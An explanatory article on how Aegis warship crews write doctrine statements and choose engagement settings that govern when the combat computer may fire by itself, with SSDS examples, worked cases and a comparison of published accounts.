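# Aegis doctrine statements and engagement modes: how a warship is told when it may fire by itself

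## What is Aegis, and what does "doctrine" mean inside it?

Aegis is the combat system aboard most of the US Navy's large surface warships and those of several allies. It connects a ship's radar, computers and weapons so that a small team can find an approaching aircraft or missile, identify it and shoot it down, within seconds if need be. The crew can hand part of this work to the computer in advance by entering rules called doctrine statements. Each statement specifies an action for the computer to take when a radar contact meets certain conditions. Under one kind of statement, the computer fires without a further order from anyone aboard.

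Aegis is named after the shield of Zeus. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an official Navy history, traces the idea for the system to the faults of Talos, Terrier and Tartar, three mid-century missile systems that engineers had developed separately and that worked poorly together. The Navy installed the first engineering model of the Aegis radar in a test ship in 1973 and commissioned the first Aegis warship, the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, in 1983, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

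Aegis has had automation from the start. *Fire Control Systems*, a chapter from a 20th-century Navy training manual, describes Aegis as the Navy's first system capable of "a fully automatic reaction to intense air warfare". Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, went further in a 2021 interview, The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*. He said Aegis could in theory have run fully autonomously "from day one", and that how far it does so depends on how much the people aboard trust it.

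Two classes of American ship carry Aegis today: the Ticonderoga-class cruisers and the Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. The Navy bought 27 of the cruisers, began retiring the last 22 in fiscal year 2022 and wants all of them gone by the end of fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG(X) Next-Generation Destroyer Program*. The destroyers, the first of which entered service in 1991, now make up most of the Aegis fleet. The Navy had procured 97 of them through fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG-51 and DDG-1000 Destroyer Programs* (2025), though that number includes ships still in the shipyards. The Navy's own fact sheet lists 84 Aegis ships in service, but it counts all 22 cruisers and is out of date. The three Zumwalt-class destroyers use a different combat system.

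Lockheed Martin's *Aegis Combat System* lists Japan, Australia, South Korea, Spain, Norway and Canada as users outside the United States, and claims more than 120 ships worldwide. Canada's Aegis ships are not yet in service.

### One contact, from detection to intercept

In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a former destroyer commander gives the example of an unknown object that appears at 10,000 feet, moving at 340 knots towards the aircraft carrier his ship is protecting.

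The radar is the first part of Aegis to detect an object. On most Aegis ships this is the AN/SPY-1, whose four fixed faces send beams in every direction at once, so the ship can look again without waiting for an antenna to rotate. The newest destroyers carry the more sensitive SPY-6. Public figures for how many objects SPY-1 can track at once range from "more than 100" to "hundreds". Some of what appears on the display is clutter, meaning stray radar returns. The former commander said watchstanders in the Red Sea regularly see what looks like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots, which then vanishes. He worried that a crew used to dismissing clutter might one day dismiss a missile.

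If the contact persists, it becomes a track. A track is the computer's running record of an object: a number, a position, a course and speed, and any information about its identity. A component called Command and Decision (C&D) keeps this record and, in Watermolen's account, merges the data from several sensors into a single track file. *AN/SPY-1 Radar System*, another section of the old training manual, defines C&D as a "manned computer and display complex", so the name originally included the operators as well as the machine. Later writers mostly use it for the computer, and that is what it means here.

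From this point on, C&D and the weapons work from the track, which can contain wrong information about the aircraft. The former commander described enemy drones flying at the same bearing and range as a friendly jet but slightly lower, so the radar or a watchstander would sometimes "swap tracks" and attach one object's history to the other. His crews trained to reselect the track, look again and repeat the query. He said this is hard with a couple of aircraft and very hard with fifteen aircraft plus missiles and drones.

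Identification comes next and is the least mechanical step. C&D manages identification friend or foe (IFF) challenges, in which the ship sends a coded radio query and a transponder on the aircraft replies. Some reply modes are military, while airliners use others. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly or civilian. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence, since neither an enemy nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will answer. The watch therefore also considers the object's flight path, height, any radar or radio signals it emits, and reports from other ships. In the example, the former commander first thought the unknown was an F/A-18 returning to the carrier, and he expected other systems aboard to confirm it soon.

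A ship receives other ships' identifications over Link 16, a datalink that a naval force uses to share its tracks. This helps, but it means a track's identity may come from outside the ship. The former commander said that someone elsewhere in the force can impose a label on a track even when another ship identifies it differently. Any rule that depends on identity will then depend on that label.

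If the contact turns out to be hostile, C&D passes the engagement to the Weapons Control System, which schedules it, calculates when to launch and where missile and target will meet, and afterwards assesses the result. Accounts differ on who picks the weapon. Watermolen writes that operators select it and the computer does the calculations. Calabrese described software that pairs weapons with targets, weighing, for example, whether to fire a long-range missile early or wait. Both can be true, since the division of labour depends on the mode the captain has chosen, and the software may have taken on more of the work over four decades.

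On current ships, the missile launches from the Mk 41, a block of vertical cells set into the deck. The SPY-1 radar guides it through the middle of its flight. For the last stretch, many missiles need a second radar, an illuminator, which lights up the target so that the missile can home on the reflection. A cruiser has four illuminators and an Arleigh Burke destroyer has three, but the Weapons Control System can share them among a larger number of missiles in the air because each target needs illumination only for a short time before impact. Newer missiles such as the SM-6 carry their own radar seekers, which further reduces the need for illuminators.

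The Federation of American Scientists' *AN/SPY-1 Radar*, a set of older unclassified notes, gives less than ten seconds from first detection to first movement of a missile. The notes list this time among the system's strengths, beside the words "fully/semiautomatic", so the figure is best read as how fast the equipment can respond when nobody pauses to think. It gives little indication of how long a crew would take over an ambiguous contact like the one above.

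### Who is watching

The people who follow that contact sit in the combat information center (CIC), a dim compartment full of screens. Ziezulewicz puts the watch at 10 to 20 sailors. An Aegis captain quoted in Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, put it at 10 or 12. Only some of them monitor the air picture. Others follow surface ships, listen for submarines, match electronic signals to tracks or talk to aircraft, often with a different radio circuit in each ear.

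Enlisted specialists called fire controlmen do much of the hands-on work. The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman (AEGIS) (FCA)* (2025), the official list of what these sailors must be able to do, assigns tracking an air contact and engaging it with a missile to petty officers third class, the most junior grade of petty officer. It assigns classifying the contact to petty officers first class, two grades higher. The list also has junior sailors configure Aegis to the commanding officer's "battle orders", so the captain chooses the settings and the sailors on watch enter them.

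The tactical action officer (TAO) runs the room. A missile may arrive while the captain is asleep, so an officer who can fight the ship on the captain's behalf is always on watch. Okerman (2019), in *This is the TAO*, describes the primary job as the self-defense of the ship. Okerman was writing about an aircraft carrier, which does not use Aegis, but the role is much the same. The Navy later set up a nine-week course for Aegis TAOs. Timberlake (2021), in *War is Not Fought in a Vacuum*, explained that the course was needed because existing publications prepared crews for one threat from one direction in good weather, while a serious opponent might fire hundreds of missiles.

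The captain remains responsible for all of it. According to Scharre, only the captain may activate the rules that govern weapons, and may delegate that power to the tactical action officer (TAO) on watch only through written orders. Granting authority in advance like this is called predelegation. Writing a rule that lets the computer fire is also predelegation, to a machine instead of an officer.

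### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons say a person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until that person acts, for example by pressing a button. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon will fire by itself once its conditions are met, but the person is watching and can stop it. Of the four Aegis settings that Scharre describes, three keep a person in the loop and one, Auto-Special, puts a person on the loop.

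In the first case, no missile launches if the operator is distracted or overwhelmed, whereas in the second case one does. The power to stop an engagement is useful only if the operator has time to use it, and an object at 780 knots covers thirteen nautical miles in a minute.

People in the business use the phrase "in the loop" loosely. Calabrese told The War Zone that events now move so fast that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". A moment later he spoke of operators in the loop who know what is happening and can exercise "command by negation", the naval term for letting an action go ahead unless someone forbids it. In the terms above, such an operator is on the loop. An assurance that Aegis has a human in the loop could therefore refer to either arrangement. Calabrese also works for the company that sells the automation, which is a reason to treat his claim about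 time as an argument rather than a measurement.

### Two meanings of "doctrine"

In ordinary military usage, doctrine means the agreed principles on how to fight, written for people to study and apply with judgment, not for a computer to execute. A joint U.S. Navy and Marine Corps publication on command and control uses the word this way when it lists "cohesive doctrine" among the foundations of command, alongside professional leadership and training.

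Inside Aegis, "doctrine" has a much narrower meaning. According to *Fire Control Systems*, operators control the programs of three components (C&D, the Weapons Control System and the SPY radar) through doctrine statements, which "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions". Scharre calls them "essentially programs or algorithms". Some govern functions other than firing, such as the radar, and the Federation of American Scientists' notes mention identification doctrine alongside weapons doctrine.

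The two senses of "doctrine" can make a sentence sound absurd to an outsider. Captain Pete Galluch, then head of the Navy's Aegis training center at Dahlgren, Virginia, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing the Persian Gulf for months with "no active doctrine". He meant that the weapons rules were written and tested but switched off, not that his ship lacked principles. From here on, "doctrine statement" always means a rule in the computer, and so does "doctrine" alone unless the text says otherwise.

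### What outsiders can know

The Navy classifies the doctrine statements its ships carry and the values in them. The public evidence about them varies in quality.

Official descriptions are reliable about what the components are, but tend to read like advertising about how well they work. The training manual is more precise and has the plainest definition of a doctrine statement, but it describes equipment from before 2000. Occupational standards show who does which job, but not how. Academic theses cover how information moves through an Aegis ship, and specifications exist for parts of the system. Accident investigations are the most detailed sources, though they cover only days when something went badly wrong. Aegis records its own data, so investigators can compare what the screens showed with what the crew believed, as they did after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

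Much of the rest comes from interviews. Some of the officers who spoke to Ziezulewicz did so anonymously, so they may have been franker, but their accounts are harder to check. Scharre gives the fullest public account of the engagement settings, based largely on one visit to Dahlgren, where he interviewed Galluch and watched a team run mock engagements in a simulator. The Navy let him report what he saw but not record the exact words of the commands. His book describes practice as of 2018, as one experienced captain explained it, and the Navy has since introduced a new generation of Aegis software, Baseline 10.

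## What does a doctrine statement say, and how does the computer apply it?

In plain English, the conditions and action of a doctrine statement might read, "If an unidentified air track is faster than 500 knots and heading for the ship, recommend an engagement." Real Aegis statements are classified, so most of the detail has to come from a related system.

That system is the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), which the Navy built for ships without Aegis, mainly aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. SSDS crews also enter doctrine statements. A 2001 article by engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped design the system, includes an example statement with its fields filled in.

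### A published example

*Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) sets out one statement that covers three defenses: the short-range Rolling Airframe Missile, the rapid-fire Phalanx gun, and decoys combined with deceptive jamming. The statement's main entries are listed below.

| Condition or setting | Rolling Airframe Missile | Phalanx gun | Decoys and jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
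| Identity threshold | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Source of the track | Radar | Radar | Any |
| Invalid replies to military IFF | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum speed | 500 knots | 500 knots | Left open |
| Sensitivity | Normal | Sensitive | Normal |
| Automation | Auto | Auto | Semi-auto |
| Missiles authorized | 2 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Operators can also enter a type of platform, an altitude and a maximum closest point of approach, which is how near the object will pass if it holds its course. The example leaves all three unspecified. Operators assign each statement to a geographic sector around the ship rather than entering range and bearing in separate rows, so they could use one rule toward the open sea and another toward a busy coast.

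The "unknown" threshold in the identity row presumably admits unknown tracks and any identified as more hostile. With these entries, SSDS would launch two missiles at a fast object that nobody had identified as hostile, provided it had also failed one IFF check (the likely meaning of the "1", which the article does not explain). The form allows these settings, although this example is an illustration in a technical journal and not taken from a ship at sea.

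We can only infer how much of this applies to Aegis. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a generic Navy specification for combat system manuals that does not mention Aegis, offers some support. It refers to a "doctrine management function" through which people adjust and select the system's automated reactions. It also requires manuals to cover the factors in threat evaluation, including the threat's position relative to the defended zone, its identification, course, speed and altitude. A ship's computer has limited information about a distant object, and both documents list nearly the same facts, so Aegis statements can very likely test identity, position, speed, altitude, course and IFF replies. Their exact fields and limits, and any further conditions, are not public.

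The actions are somewhat better documented. For Aegis, the public sources mention doctrine for identifying tracks, controlling the radar, and preparing or carrying out engagements. For SSDS, they describe alerting the operators, recommending an engagement, deploying decoys and firing. These sources don't make clear whether an Aegis statement can drop a track. *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture* (Norcutt, 2001) describes code that deletes a track once updates stop arriving, but this code is built in rather than written into doctrine by the crew.

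Aegis and SSDS use "Auto" differently and control different weapons, which matters when reading one system as a guide to the other. In SSDS, "Auto" means that the computer orders the engagement itself. Auto SM in Aegis still requires a person to act before a missile launches, so the nearest match to the SSDS term is Auto-Special. SSDS directs short-range defenses, while an Aegis ship also carries missiles that reach much farther, so a badly written Aegis statement could endanger aircraft over a far larger area.

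### From track to action

Norcutt describes a track in SSDS as an entity with attributes, such as position, velocity, identification and engagement status. One piece of software updates the track's position and velocity, another supplies its identity, and another issues the order to engage. Each sends a message when something changes, and the others can react.

The computer therefore keeps checking each track, because one that meets no statement now may meet one a few seconds later, after it has descended, sped up or acquired a different identity. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) illustrates this with a fictional night attack. An aircraft leaves a stream of commercial traffic, and its label changes from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile". When missiles separate from it, the label becomes "positive hostile". The officers on several ships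 entered their doctrine earlier that evening, and nobody rewrites it during the attack. The change in this one attribute is enough to make the rules apply. As the label changes, SSDS alerts the officers, and they engage first in semi-automatic and then in fully automatic mode.

SSDS applies a further condition, which the table shows only as "sensitivity": how confident the computer must be that the track is a real object and not clutter. For each track, the software estimates how long the ship would have to wait, in current conditions, for a false track of equal quality to appear. The track's quality score is the base-10 logarithm of that time in hours:

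quality = log₁₀(mean hours between false tracks)

If clutter would produce such a track once in 24 hours, the score is log₁₀(24), or 1.38. Further detections raise the score and missed ones lower it. Prengaman and colleagues give the threshold for each action as a false-track rate. Alerting the operators requires a rate no worse than one in 24 hours, and recommending fire requires one in *x* hours, where *x* is classified. Ordinary automatic fire requires one in 10*x* hours for Phalanx and one in 100*x* hours for missiles, so a missile launch needs a score two points higher than a recommendation does.

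Choosing "Sensitive" over "Normal" lowers the required score, so the ship can fire earlier but will also fire more false shots. Prengaman and colleagues call the added risk slight, but they also list a "quick-reaction" form of automatic fire that allows one false alarm in *x* hours, the same standard as for a recommendation. They do not say whether "Sensitive" means that level. If it does, the ship could launch a missile at the kind of track that clutter produces a hundred times as often as the normal standard allows. An officer choosing from a menu could not infer this from the word "Sensitive" and would have to know it from training.

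Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001), in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*, write that the average time between false engagements should be much longer than the expected life of the combat system. A false engagement here means firing when no object is there. The score measures whether an object exists and gives little information about whose it is, so an airliner in clear weather may produce an excellent track. Prengaman and colleagues treat shots at real but harmless objects as a separate and "very serious" problem, to be solved by better identification.

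### Single statements and packages

An Aegis ship carries many doctrine statements. Captain Galluch told Scharre that a crew could activate them one at a time, in groups, or all at once with a single button. Crews sort the statements broadly into non-saturation doctrine, for situations in which people have time to consider each threat, and saturation doctrine, for attacks with more threats than the watch can handle one by one.

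Each statement also has its own degree of automation. Scharre gives the example of one statement that applies Auto SM to aircraft and another that applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which may leave less warning. With both active, the ship would wait for a person before firing at aircraft but fire by itself at cruise missiles. A description of a ship as "in Auto-Special" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies which tracks the Auto-Special statements cover.

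The SSDS example has the same feature on a smaller scale, with the missile and gun on Auto and the decoys on Semi-auto. One might expect the reverse, since launching a decoy by mistake does less harm than firing a missile by mistake. The paper does not explain the choice, and the entries may be there only to show that they can differ.

### Four tracks and one statement

The effect of the conditions is easiest to see in a worked example. All the values below are invented, and the conditions follow the public SSDS fields, not any known Aegis statement. Suppose a captain wants protection from sea-skimming missiles, which fly just above the waves and appear over the horizon at short range. The statement reads:

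*Fire two missiles, without waiting for approval, at any air track that has the identity "unknown" or "hostile", is below 500 feet, is faster than 450 knots, is within 12 nautical miles, will pass within 2 nautical miles of the ship, and has given no valid reply to three IFF queries.*

A track has to meet every condition. Four tracks come within range, with these entries in the track file:

| | Cruise missile | Airliner on its route | Friendly fighter, IFF failed | Slow attack drone |
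|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unknown | Civilian | Unknown | Hostile |
| Altitude | 50 ft | 31,000 ft | 400 ft | 300 ft |
| Speed | 560 knots | 470 knots | 480 knots | 100 knots |
| Range | 11 nmi | 10 nmi | 10 nmi | 8 nmi |
| Closest approach | 0.1 nmi | 1 nmi | 1 nmi | 0.2 nmi |
| IFF reply | None | Valid | None | None |
| Computer's action | Fires | None | Fires | None |
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

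The cruise missile meets all six conditions, and the ship fires with about 70 seconds to spare. Even this case depends on good data. Thomas and colleagues point out that a simple tracking program may project a weaving missile's path away from the ship when the missile has already turned back. The track would then fail the closest-approach condition, and the statement would not apply. The team designed a special filter for SSDS partly to deal with this.

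The airliner meets the conditions on speed, range and closest approach, but fails those on identity, altitude and IFF. The computer would fire on it only if all three of those entries were wrong at once. The airliner is this safe largely because the statement is written for low-flying targets. A statement for high-flying enemy aircraft could not have a 500-foot ceiling, so only the airliner's identity and IFF reply would prevent the computer from firing on it. If a radar or a watchstander swapped its track with another aircraft's, both entries might be wrong.

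The fighter is the hardest case because its track file is accurate but does not show that it is friendly. The file correctly lists its identity as unknown and records that it has not replied. Thomas and colleagues explain that a friendly aircraft may fail to answer because it is passing through a patch of sky where signals fade. SSDS is therefore meant to query a target at least three times before engaging, if time allows, and to space the queries so that they do not all fall inside the same patch. Repeating the query does not help if the aircraft's transponder is broken.

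The captain could change the rule to protect friendly aircraft, but each change would make the ship more likely to let a missile through, because the fighter and the missile look so similar in the entries that the rule tests. He could require the identity "hostile" and remove "unknown", which would save the fighter but also spare the cruise missile until it was labelled hostile. He could lower the ceiling to 200 feet, which would save this fighter but not one at 150 feet, and would let through a missile at 250. He could exclude a sector through which friendly aircraft return, but an enemy might use the same route. The remedy is better data, such as a Link 16 report from the carrier that launched the aircraft.

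With the drone, the fault is in the rule. The track file is complete and correct, and lists the drone as hostile, but the drone's speed is 350 knots below the minimum. The crew can still engage it themselves, but the danger is that they expect the computer to do so. Lowering the minimum to 80 knots would cover the drone, but also any unidentified helicopter or light aircraft that flew low towards the ship without answering IFF. A better answer would be to add a second statement. It could be Semi-Auto, under which the computer prepares the shot and a person decides whether to fire, because at 100 knots the drone needs almost five minutes to cover eight miles.

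### When statements overlap

Suppose the captain writes the second statement for any unknown or hostile air track below 1,000 feet and faster than 60 knots, but forgets to set an upper speed limit. The cruise missile then meets both statements, so the computer has one instruction to fire and another to wait for a person.

No public source explains how Command and Decision settles such a conflict. If the more cautious statement prevails, the ship cannot fire at the missile that the first statement was written to stop until someone presses a button. If the more automatic one prevails, a captain cannot protect a busy air corridor by adding a cautious statement, because any broader automatic statement would override it. A fixed order of priority would avoid both problems, but only if the order is set correctly. Galluch told Scharre that crews examine how the statements in a package overlap before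 they rely on it. This suggests that overlaps are common and that their effects are not always obvious from the individual statements.

Some overlap is deliberate, because layered defense uses missiles, then the gun, with decoys as well. An unidentified track at 600 knots could satisfy all three columns of the SSDS example. But weapons can interfere with each other, and in Whitely's story the officers take this "mutual interference" into account when they enter their doctrine.

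The opposite problem is a gap between statements. If the captain corrects the second statement by limiting it to tracks between 60 and 300 knots, an attacker at 380 knots matches neither statement. The computer might not display a warning, because it does not treat an unmatched track as an error.

Statements of different kinds can also interact, in ways that are harder to see. SSDS, like Aegis, has separate doctrine for identification. Suppose an identification statement labels a track "hostile" if it is low, fast and silent on IFF, and an engagement statement fires only on hostile tracks. Together they would fire on the friendly fighter, because the first would label it hostile. The engagement statement looks cautious when read alone, but its "hostile" requirement would add no new evidence. This possibility follows from the structure and is not a documented fault, but it is a good reason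 to read a ship's statements as a set.

### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

The public accounts of Aegis and SSDS doctrine describe rules that people write. A learned classifier would do the same job differently. Engineers would train it on many recorded tracks of missiles, airliners, fighters and drones until it could estimate how likely a new track was to be hostile. The crew might then set a single threshold, such as 95 percent, in place of the six conditions above.

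An officer can read a written rule. Anyone who knows the sea-skimmer statement can work out what the computer will do with a track at 449 knots and with one at 451, and a crew can test tracks on either side of each limit. When the drone gets through, they can find the condition responsible, change it, and reason about which other tracks the statement would then cover. A classifier's answer depends on a very large number of values that training has adjusted together, so testers can try many tracks but cannot tell from the values what it will do with the rest. Retraining it to catch slow drones might also change its answers about helicopters, even though no one decided that it should.

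The written rule, however, is crude. It sharply distinguishes 449 knots from 451 and takes no account of anything its author did not list. A classifier might use the way a returning fighter turns and slows to tell it from a missile when the six conditions cannot. This would help, but how much it would help in war is uncertain because records of actual attacks are scarce and an enemy can fly in ways that the training data do not contain.

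A classifier that works from the same track file as the rule gets the same missing data if the transponder is dead, and the same wrong data if the radar has swapped two tracks.

The contrast between a readable rule and a learned classifier is also only partial, because the rule already depends on statistics that the crew cannot read in it. Prengaman and colleagues describe how SSDS combines detections from several sensors through Bayesian likelihood functions, which update the odds that a track is real as evidence arrives. Thomas and colleagues describe software that compares a target's movements with stored patterns and adjusts the tracking to match. These methods are not learned classifiers, but they determine the numbers that are tested against the rule. If the Navy were to put a learned classifier into the identification step, the doctrine statement would not have to change. A captain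 could still read every line of it, including the condition "identity: hostile", but could not read how the system decided what counts as hostile.

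## What do the manual, semi-automatic, automatic and casualty modes permit?

Scharre describes four Aegis settings for engaging a target. In the manual setting, no engagement doctrine is active, and the crew carry out each engagement themselves. Semi-Auto, Auto SM and Auto-Special are types of doctrine that assign progressively more of the work to C&D, the computer that applies the ship's rules. This work includes calculating the firing solution, which is when to launch and where the missile and its target will meet.

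| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Follows the track and supports the crew's calculations | Choose the track, work through the engagement and fire | No missile launches |
| Semi-Auto | Generates part of the firing solution | Complete the solution, decide whether to fire, and fire | No missile launches |
| Auto SM | Does more of the engagement than under Semi-Auto | Take a positive action before the missile can launch | No missile launches |
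| Auto-Special | Completes the engagement and fires | Nothing further | A missile launches |

The last row assumes that someone has already turned the key that enables the ship's weapons.

The name "Auto SM" is misleading, because a person still has to act before the missile fires. Scharre does not explain the letters "SM", but they probably stand for Standard Missile, the family of missiles that Aegis ships use against aircraft and other missiles. If so, the name would describe the weapon that the computer prepares, not whether the computer can fire it. In SSDS, the system for ships without Aegis, "Auto" does mean that the computer fires.

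Semi-Auto and Auto SM are hard to tell apart from outside. Under both, the computer prepares a shot and then waits for the operator to fire. Scharre writes only that Auto SM automates "more" of the engagement, which might include choosing the weapon or the number of missiles. The difference could affect how well the operator knows the track before firing. An operator who has built half the firing solution has had to look at the target's course and speed, while one who only has to press a button may have read little more than a prompt. Both are "in the loop", so the term doesn't indicate how much either has checked.

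Auto-Special permits the computer to fire, but only at tracks that meet the conditions in the statement. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery 2019), a Naval War College paper by a Navy commander, lists the kinds of condition, quoting a 1987 article by John Gersh in the *Naval Engineers Journal*. An Aegis statement can test a track's position, altitude, course, speed, closest point of approach, identity and reply to IFF queries, and whether the object is in the air, on the surface or under water. These are nearly the same fields as in the published SSDS example, so that example is a better guide to Aegis than the resemblance between the two systems alone would suggest. When a track meets the conditions, according to Montgomery, the computer can calculate the shot and select the weapon without human intervention.

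### Several settings at once

Because each doctrine statement has its own setting, C&D may fire at one track while it waits for approval to engage another. The officers on watch therefore need to know which tracks it will fire at without their approval. If they wrongly expect it to wait, it will fire while they are still deciding. This does no harm if the track is a missile, but it could shoot down a friendly jet. The public accounts do not specify whether the consoles show which statement covers a given track.

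Ships do not necessarily use every setting they have. Montgomery writes that the Navy does not operate Aegis without a human in the process, and that its practice puts "a deliberate human break before engagement". Taken literally, this means that no ship ever uses Auto-Special as Scharre describes it. But Captain Galluch, the training commander whom Scharre interviewed, reserved it for a "kill or be killed" situation, which is rare but possible. The two accounts are consistent if Montgomery was describing peacetime operations, the subject of much of Montgomery's paper.

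Montgomery's and Scharre's accounts of Aegis are not fully independent. Montgomery interviewed people who had operated Aegis, including a former air defense instructor, but also cites Scharre's book on the supervised setting. Neither account describes a real engagement in which a ship fired under Auto-Special.

### The demonstration at Dahlgren

Scharre watched a team use all four settings in a simulator. Galluch played the commanding officer, and Aegis-qualified sailors sat at the same kind of terminals they would use at sea.

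For the manual shot, the team put a simulated track on the screen and Galluch ordered the sailors to target it. Three of them worked on the firing solution and reported as they finished each step. Galluch then had the tactical action officer enable the weapons. He gave the order to fire, and a sailor pressed the button. By Scharre's watch, all this took well under a minute.

With Semi-Auto doctrine active, C&D generated part of the firing solution, and the time to fire fell by more than half. Scharre describes the Auto SM shot only briefly and gives no time for it. In the Auto-Special shot, a track appeared and Galluch ordered the tactical action officer to enable the weapons. Scharre writes that "only a handful of heartbeats" passed before a sailor announced that the missiles were away.

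The table below converts these times into distances. It assumes that the manual shot took 40 seconds, the Semi-Auto shot 18 and the Auto-Special shot 5, which would all fit Scharre's description, and that the ship first detects an incoming missile 11 nautical miles away. It shows how far away that missile would be when the ship launched its own, if the incoming missile flew at 560 knots or at three times the speed of sound. Montgomery gives the higher speed to Chinese missiles in a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze.

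| Setting and assumed time to launch | Distance left, missile at 560 knots | Distance left, missile at Mach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, 40 seconds | 4.8 nmi | None: it arrived 20 seconds earlier |
| Semi-Auto, 18 seconds | 8.2 nmi | 1.1 nmi |
| Auto-Special, 5 seconds | 10.2 nmi | 8.2 nmi |

Against the slower missile, the crew can fire in time in every setting, and automation mostly gives them time for a second shot. Against the faster one, the manual shot is far too late. The Semi-Auto shot is almost certainly too late as well, because the interceptor would have about two seconds to leave its cell, turn and reach the target. Only Auto-Special gives the ship a reasonable chance.

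This result depends heavily on the detection range. If an aircraft's radar gave the ship a usable track on the same Mach 3 missile at 25 nautical miles, the crew would have 45 seconds and could fire in Semi-Auto with 27 seconds to spare. In Montgomery's story, the ship needs an operator's permission to fire, and the missiles hit it. Montgomery wrote the story to argue that the military may have to trust such systems more. It illustrates how waiting for permission could leave a ship undefended, but an author can choose a warning time short enough to support the argument.

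The demonstration probably exaggerates Auto-Special's speed advantage over manual control. Scharre's manual time includes building the firing solution. In the Auto-Special run, the track was already on the screen when Galluch ordered the weapons enabled, and C&D may have finished its calculations by then. If so, the handful of heartbeats covers only the end of the process. The Federation of American Scientists' figure of less than ten seconds from detection to missile movement suggests that the whole process need not take much longer, but that figure also describes equipment at its best.

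A bigger limitation is that Galluch had given the order to engage the track, so nobody had to work out whether it was an enemy missile, a returning fighter or clutter. At sea, identification can be the slow part. A crew that took three minutes to identify a contact and 40 seconds to fire at it would save little time with Semi-Auto. Auto-Special would save much more, but partly by letting the computer fire before anyone had finished checking the contact's identity.

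The simulator runs that Scharre describes were also single engagements, without several attackers or friendly aircraft to complicate them. The sailors were performing for a visitor and knew that a shot was coming. A tired watch at four in the morning is unlikely to match them, so "well under a minute" is better read as the time a good crew can achieve than as a typical time.

Still, the demonstration is good evidence for the order of events in each setting, since Scharre saw who acted and when. It also suggests that a ship with no active doctrine can sometimes defend itself, because a manual shot may be fast enough against one subsonic missile that the crew have already identified.

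The Navy probably has better figures than the ones Scharre timed with a watch, but they are not public. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the generic Navy specification for combat system manuals, requires such manuals to describe manual, semiautomatic and automatic capabilities, with reaction times. If the Aegis manuals follow it, they contain these figures.

### Singer's list

A different list of four modes, ending with "casualty", also circulates. It is usually traced to Peter W. Singer, who gives it in *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009), an article related to his 2009 book on military robots, *Wired for War*.

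| Singer's mode | Singer's description | Nearest setting in Scharre's account |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-Automatic | People work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what | Semi-Auto |
| Automatic Special | People set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out | Auto-Special, at least in name |
| Automatic | Operators receive the data, but "the system works without them" | Auto-Special, by its effect |
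| Casualty | The system "does what it calculates is best to keep the ship from being hit" | None |

Singer's and Scharre's lists of modes match well only on Semi-Automatic. Singer lists no manual mode and describes Semi-Automatic as giving Aegis the least autonomy, whereas Scharre watched a crew fire manually. Singer also lists Automatic Special before Automatic, and his descriptions suggest that each mode gives the computer more freedom than the one before. For Scharre, however, Auto-Special is the most automated setting. Singer's list has no counterpart to Auto SM, in which the computer handles most of the engagement but a person must still act. Someone who had learned the modes from Singer would probably mistake "Auto SM" for his "Automatic" and conclude that the ship could fire without its crew.

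Singer adds that people can override Aegis in any of its modes. This is compatible with Scharre's account, but Singer blurs the difference between overriding a shot and approving one. He writes that USS Vincennes was in Semi-Automatic mode in 1988 and that its crew authorized the firing, then describes their role as "only veto power". By his own account, the crew had to act for the ship to fire, whereas a veto is only the power to stop a launch.

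Scharre is the better source for the definitions. He names the officer who explained the settings to him, and he saw each of them in use. Singer's article gives no source for its list. The two accounts are nine years apart and the Navy updates Aegis regularly, so some labels may have changed, which could explain why "Automatic" became "Auto SM". But this probably doesn't explain why Singer's list has no manual mode, since it is hard to believe that the Navy added manual control to Aegis after 2009.

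It is unclear how widely other writers have copied Singer's list. Scharre and Montgomery both wrote after him, and neither mentions a casualty mode when describing how Aegis engages targets. *Moths to the Flame*, a popular book on computing, describes something similar, in which a captain whose ship came under overwhelming assault could hand everything over to the computer. However, it presents this as the captain's decision and does not call it a casualty mode. Any text that repeats Singer's four modes without an independent source adds no evidence for them.

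### Is "casualty" an engagement mode?

In naval usage, a casualty is often a piece of equipment that has failed. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, used the word this way in reporting on a test of Aegis software aboard the destroyer USS John Finn. The Navy scheduled the test for September 2017 but did not complete it successfully because of "target failure and test ship system casualty".

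The specification for combat system manuals uses "casualty" in the same way. It requires manuals to describe manual, semiautomatic and automatic capabilities for threat-to-weapon pairing, in which the crew or the computer assigns a weapon to each threat. It then lists four topics to cover, the last of which is pairing "under casualty conditions". This list shows how easily a reader could mistake casualty for a fourth mode, although there is no evidence that Singer or his sources read the document.

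A passage on electronic warfare separates the two ideas more clearly. The manual must first describe an engagement in normal conditions, with the system undamaged and in manual mode, and then explain what changes in other circumstances. "Automatic or semiautomatic mode" and "combat system casualties" are separate items on the list of circumstances. "Reduced manning level" is also listed separately, so "casualties" is unlikely to mean dead or injured sailors here.

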